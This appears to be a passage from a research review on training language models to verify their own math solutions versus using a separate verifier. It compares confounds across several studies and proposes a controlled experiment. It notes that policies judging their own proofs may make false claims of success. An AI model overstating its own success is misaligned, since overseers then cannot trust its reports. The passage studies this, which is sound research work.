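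| Expert-trained verifier (DeepSeekMath-V2) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

*V1* isn't in the table because every version of its model verified itself. The versions differed in whether the model judged programs one at a time or in pairs, and whether it trained on old or current programs.

The fixed copy in *Soft-SVeRL* comes closest to isolating the effect of separating the verifier from the policy. Both verifiers began with the same weights, neither learned from labelled verdicts, and the only planned difference was that one changed along with the policy. But this combines two of the five differences, because once the policy begins to learn, the fixed copy is frozen and also has different weights from the policy. Distinguishing their effects would require a second copy that was updated independently of the policy. Freezing the verifier prevented harm but brought no benefit.

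In the test with the original Qwen3-8B, the policy wasn't learning, so freezing couldn't have affected the result. But the policy had been trained further on solving problems, which may have made it a better verifier and hidden a benefit from using different weights. The comparison with the STV verifier is the most useful for a developer choosing between two complete methods, but four of the five differences could explain its result. Access to reference solutions can't fully explain it, because supervised fine-tuning on critiques written with the same references didn't help in Wu and Raghunathan's earlier tests.

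Another difference in *DeepSeekMath-V2* is that the policy judged its proof in the same response where it wrote it, while the verifier received the proof as input. Since the models in Self-Correction Bench corrected fewer errors in their own output than in their input, the policy might have made fewer false claims of success if it had assessed the proof in a new prompt, even with the same weights.

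To test the effect of separating the verifier from the policy, researchers could train identical copies of a model on the same problems and labelled verdicts in three ways. In the first, a single set of weights would learn both roles. In the second, each of two copies would learn one role, and both would keep updating. The third would freeze the verifier after the same amount of verification training. All the verifiers would then judge the same expert-labelled steps, because errors in each policy's own solutions might be easier or harder to catch. None of these studies made this comparison, and none measured how training a policy to verify itself changes its rate of false approvals on single steps.
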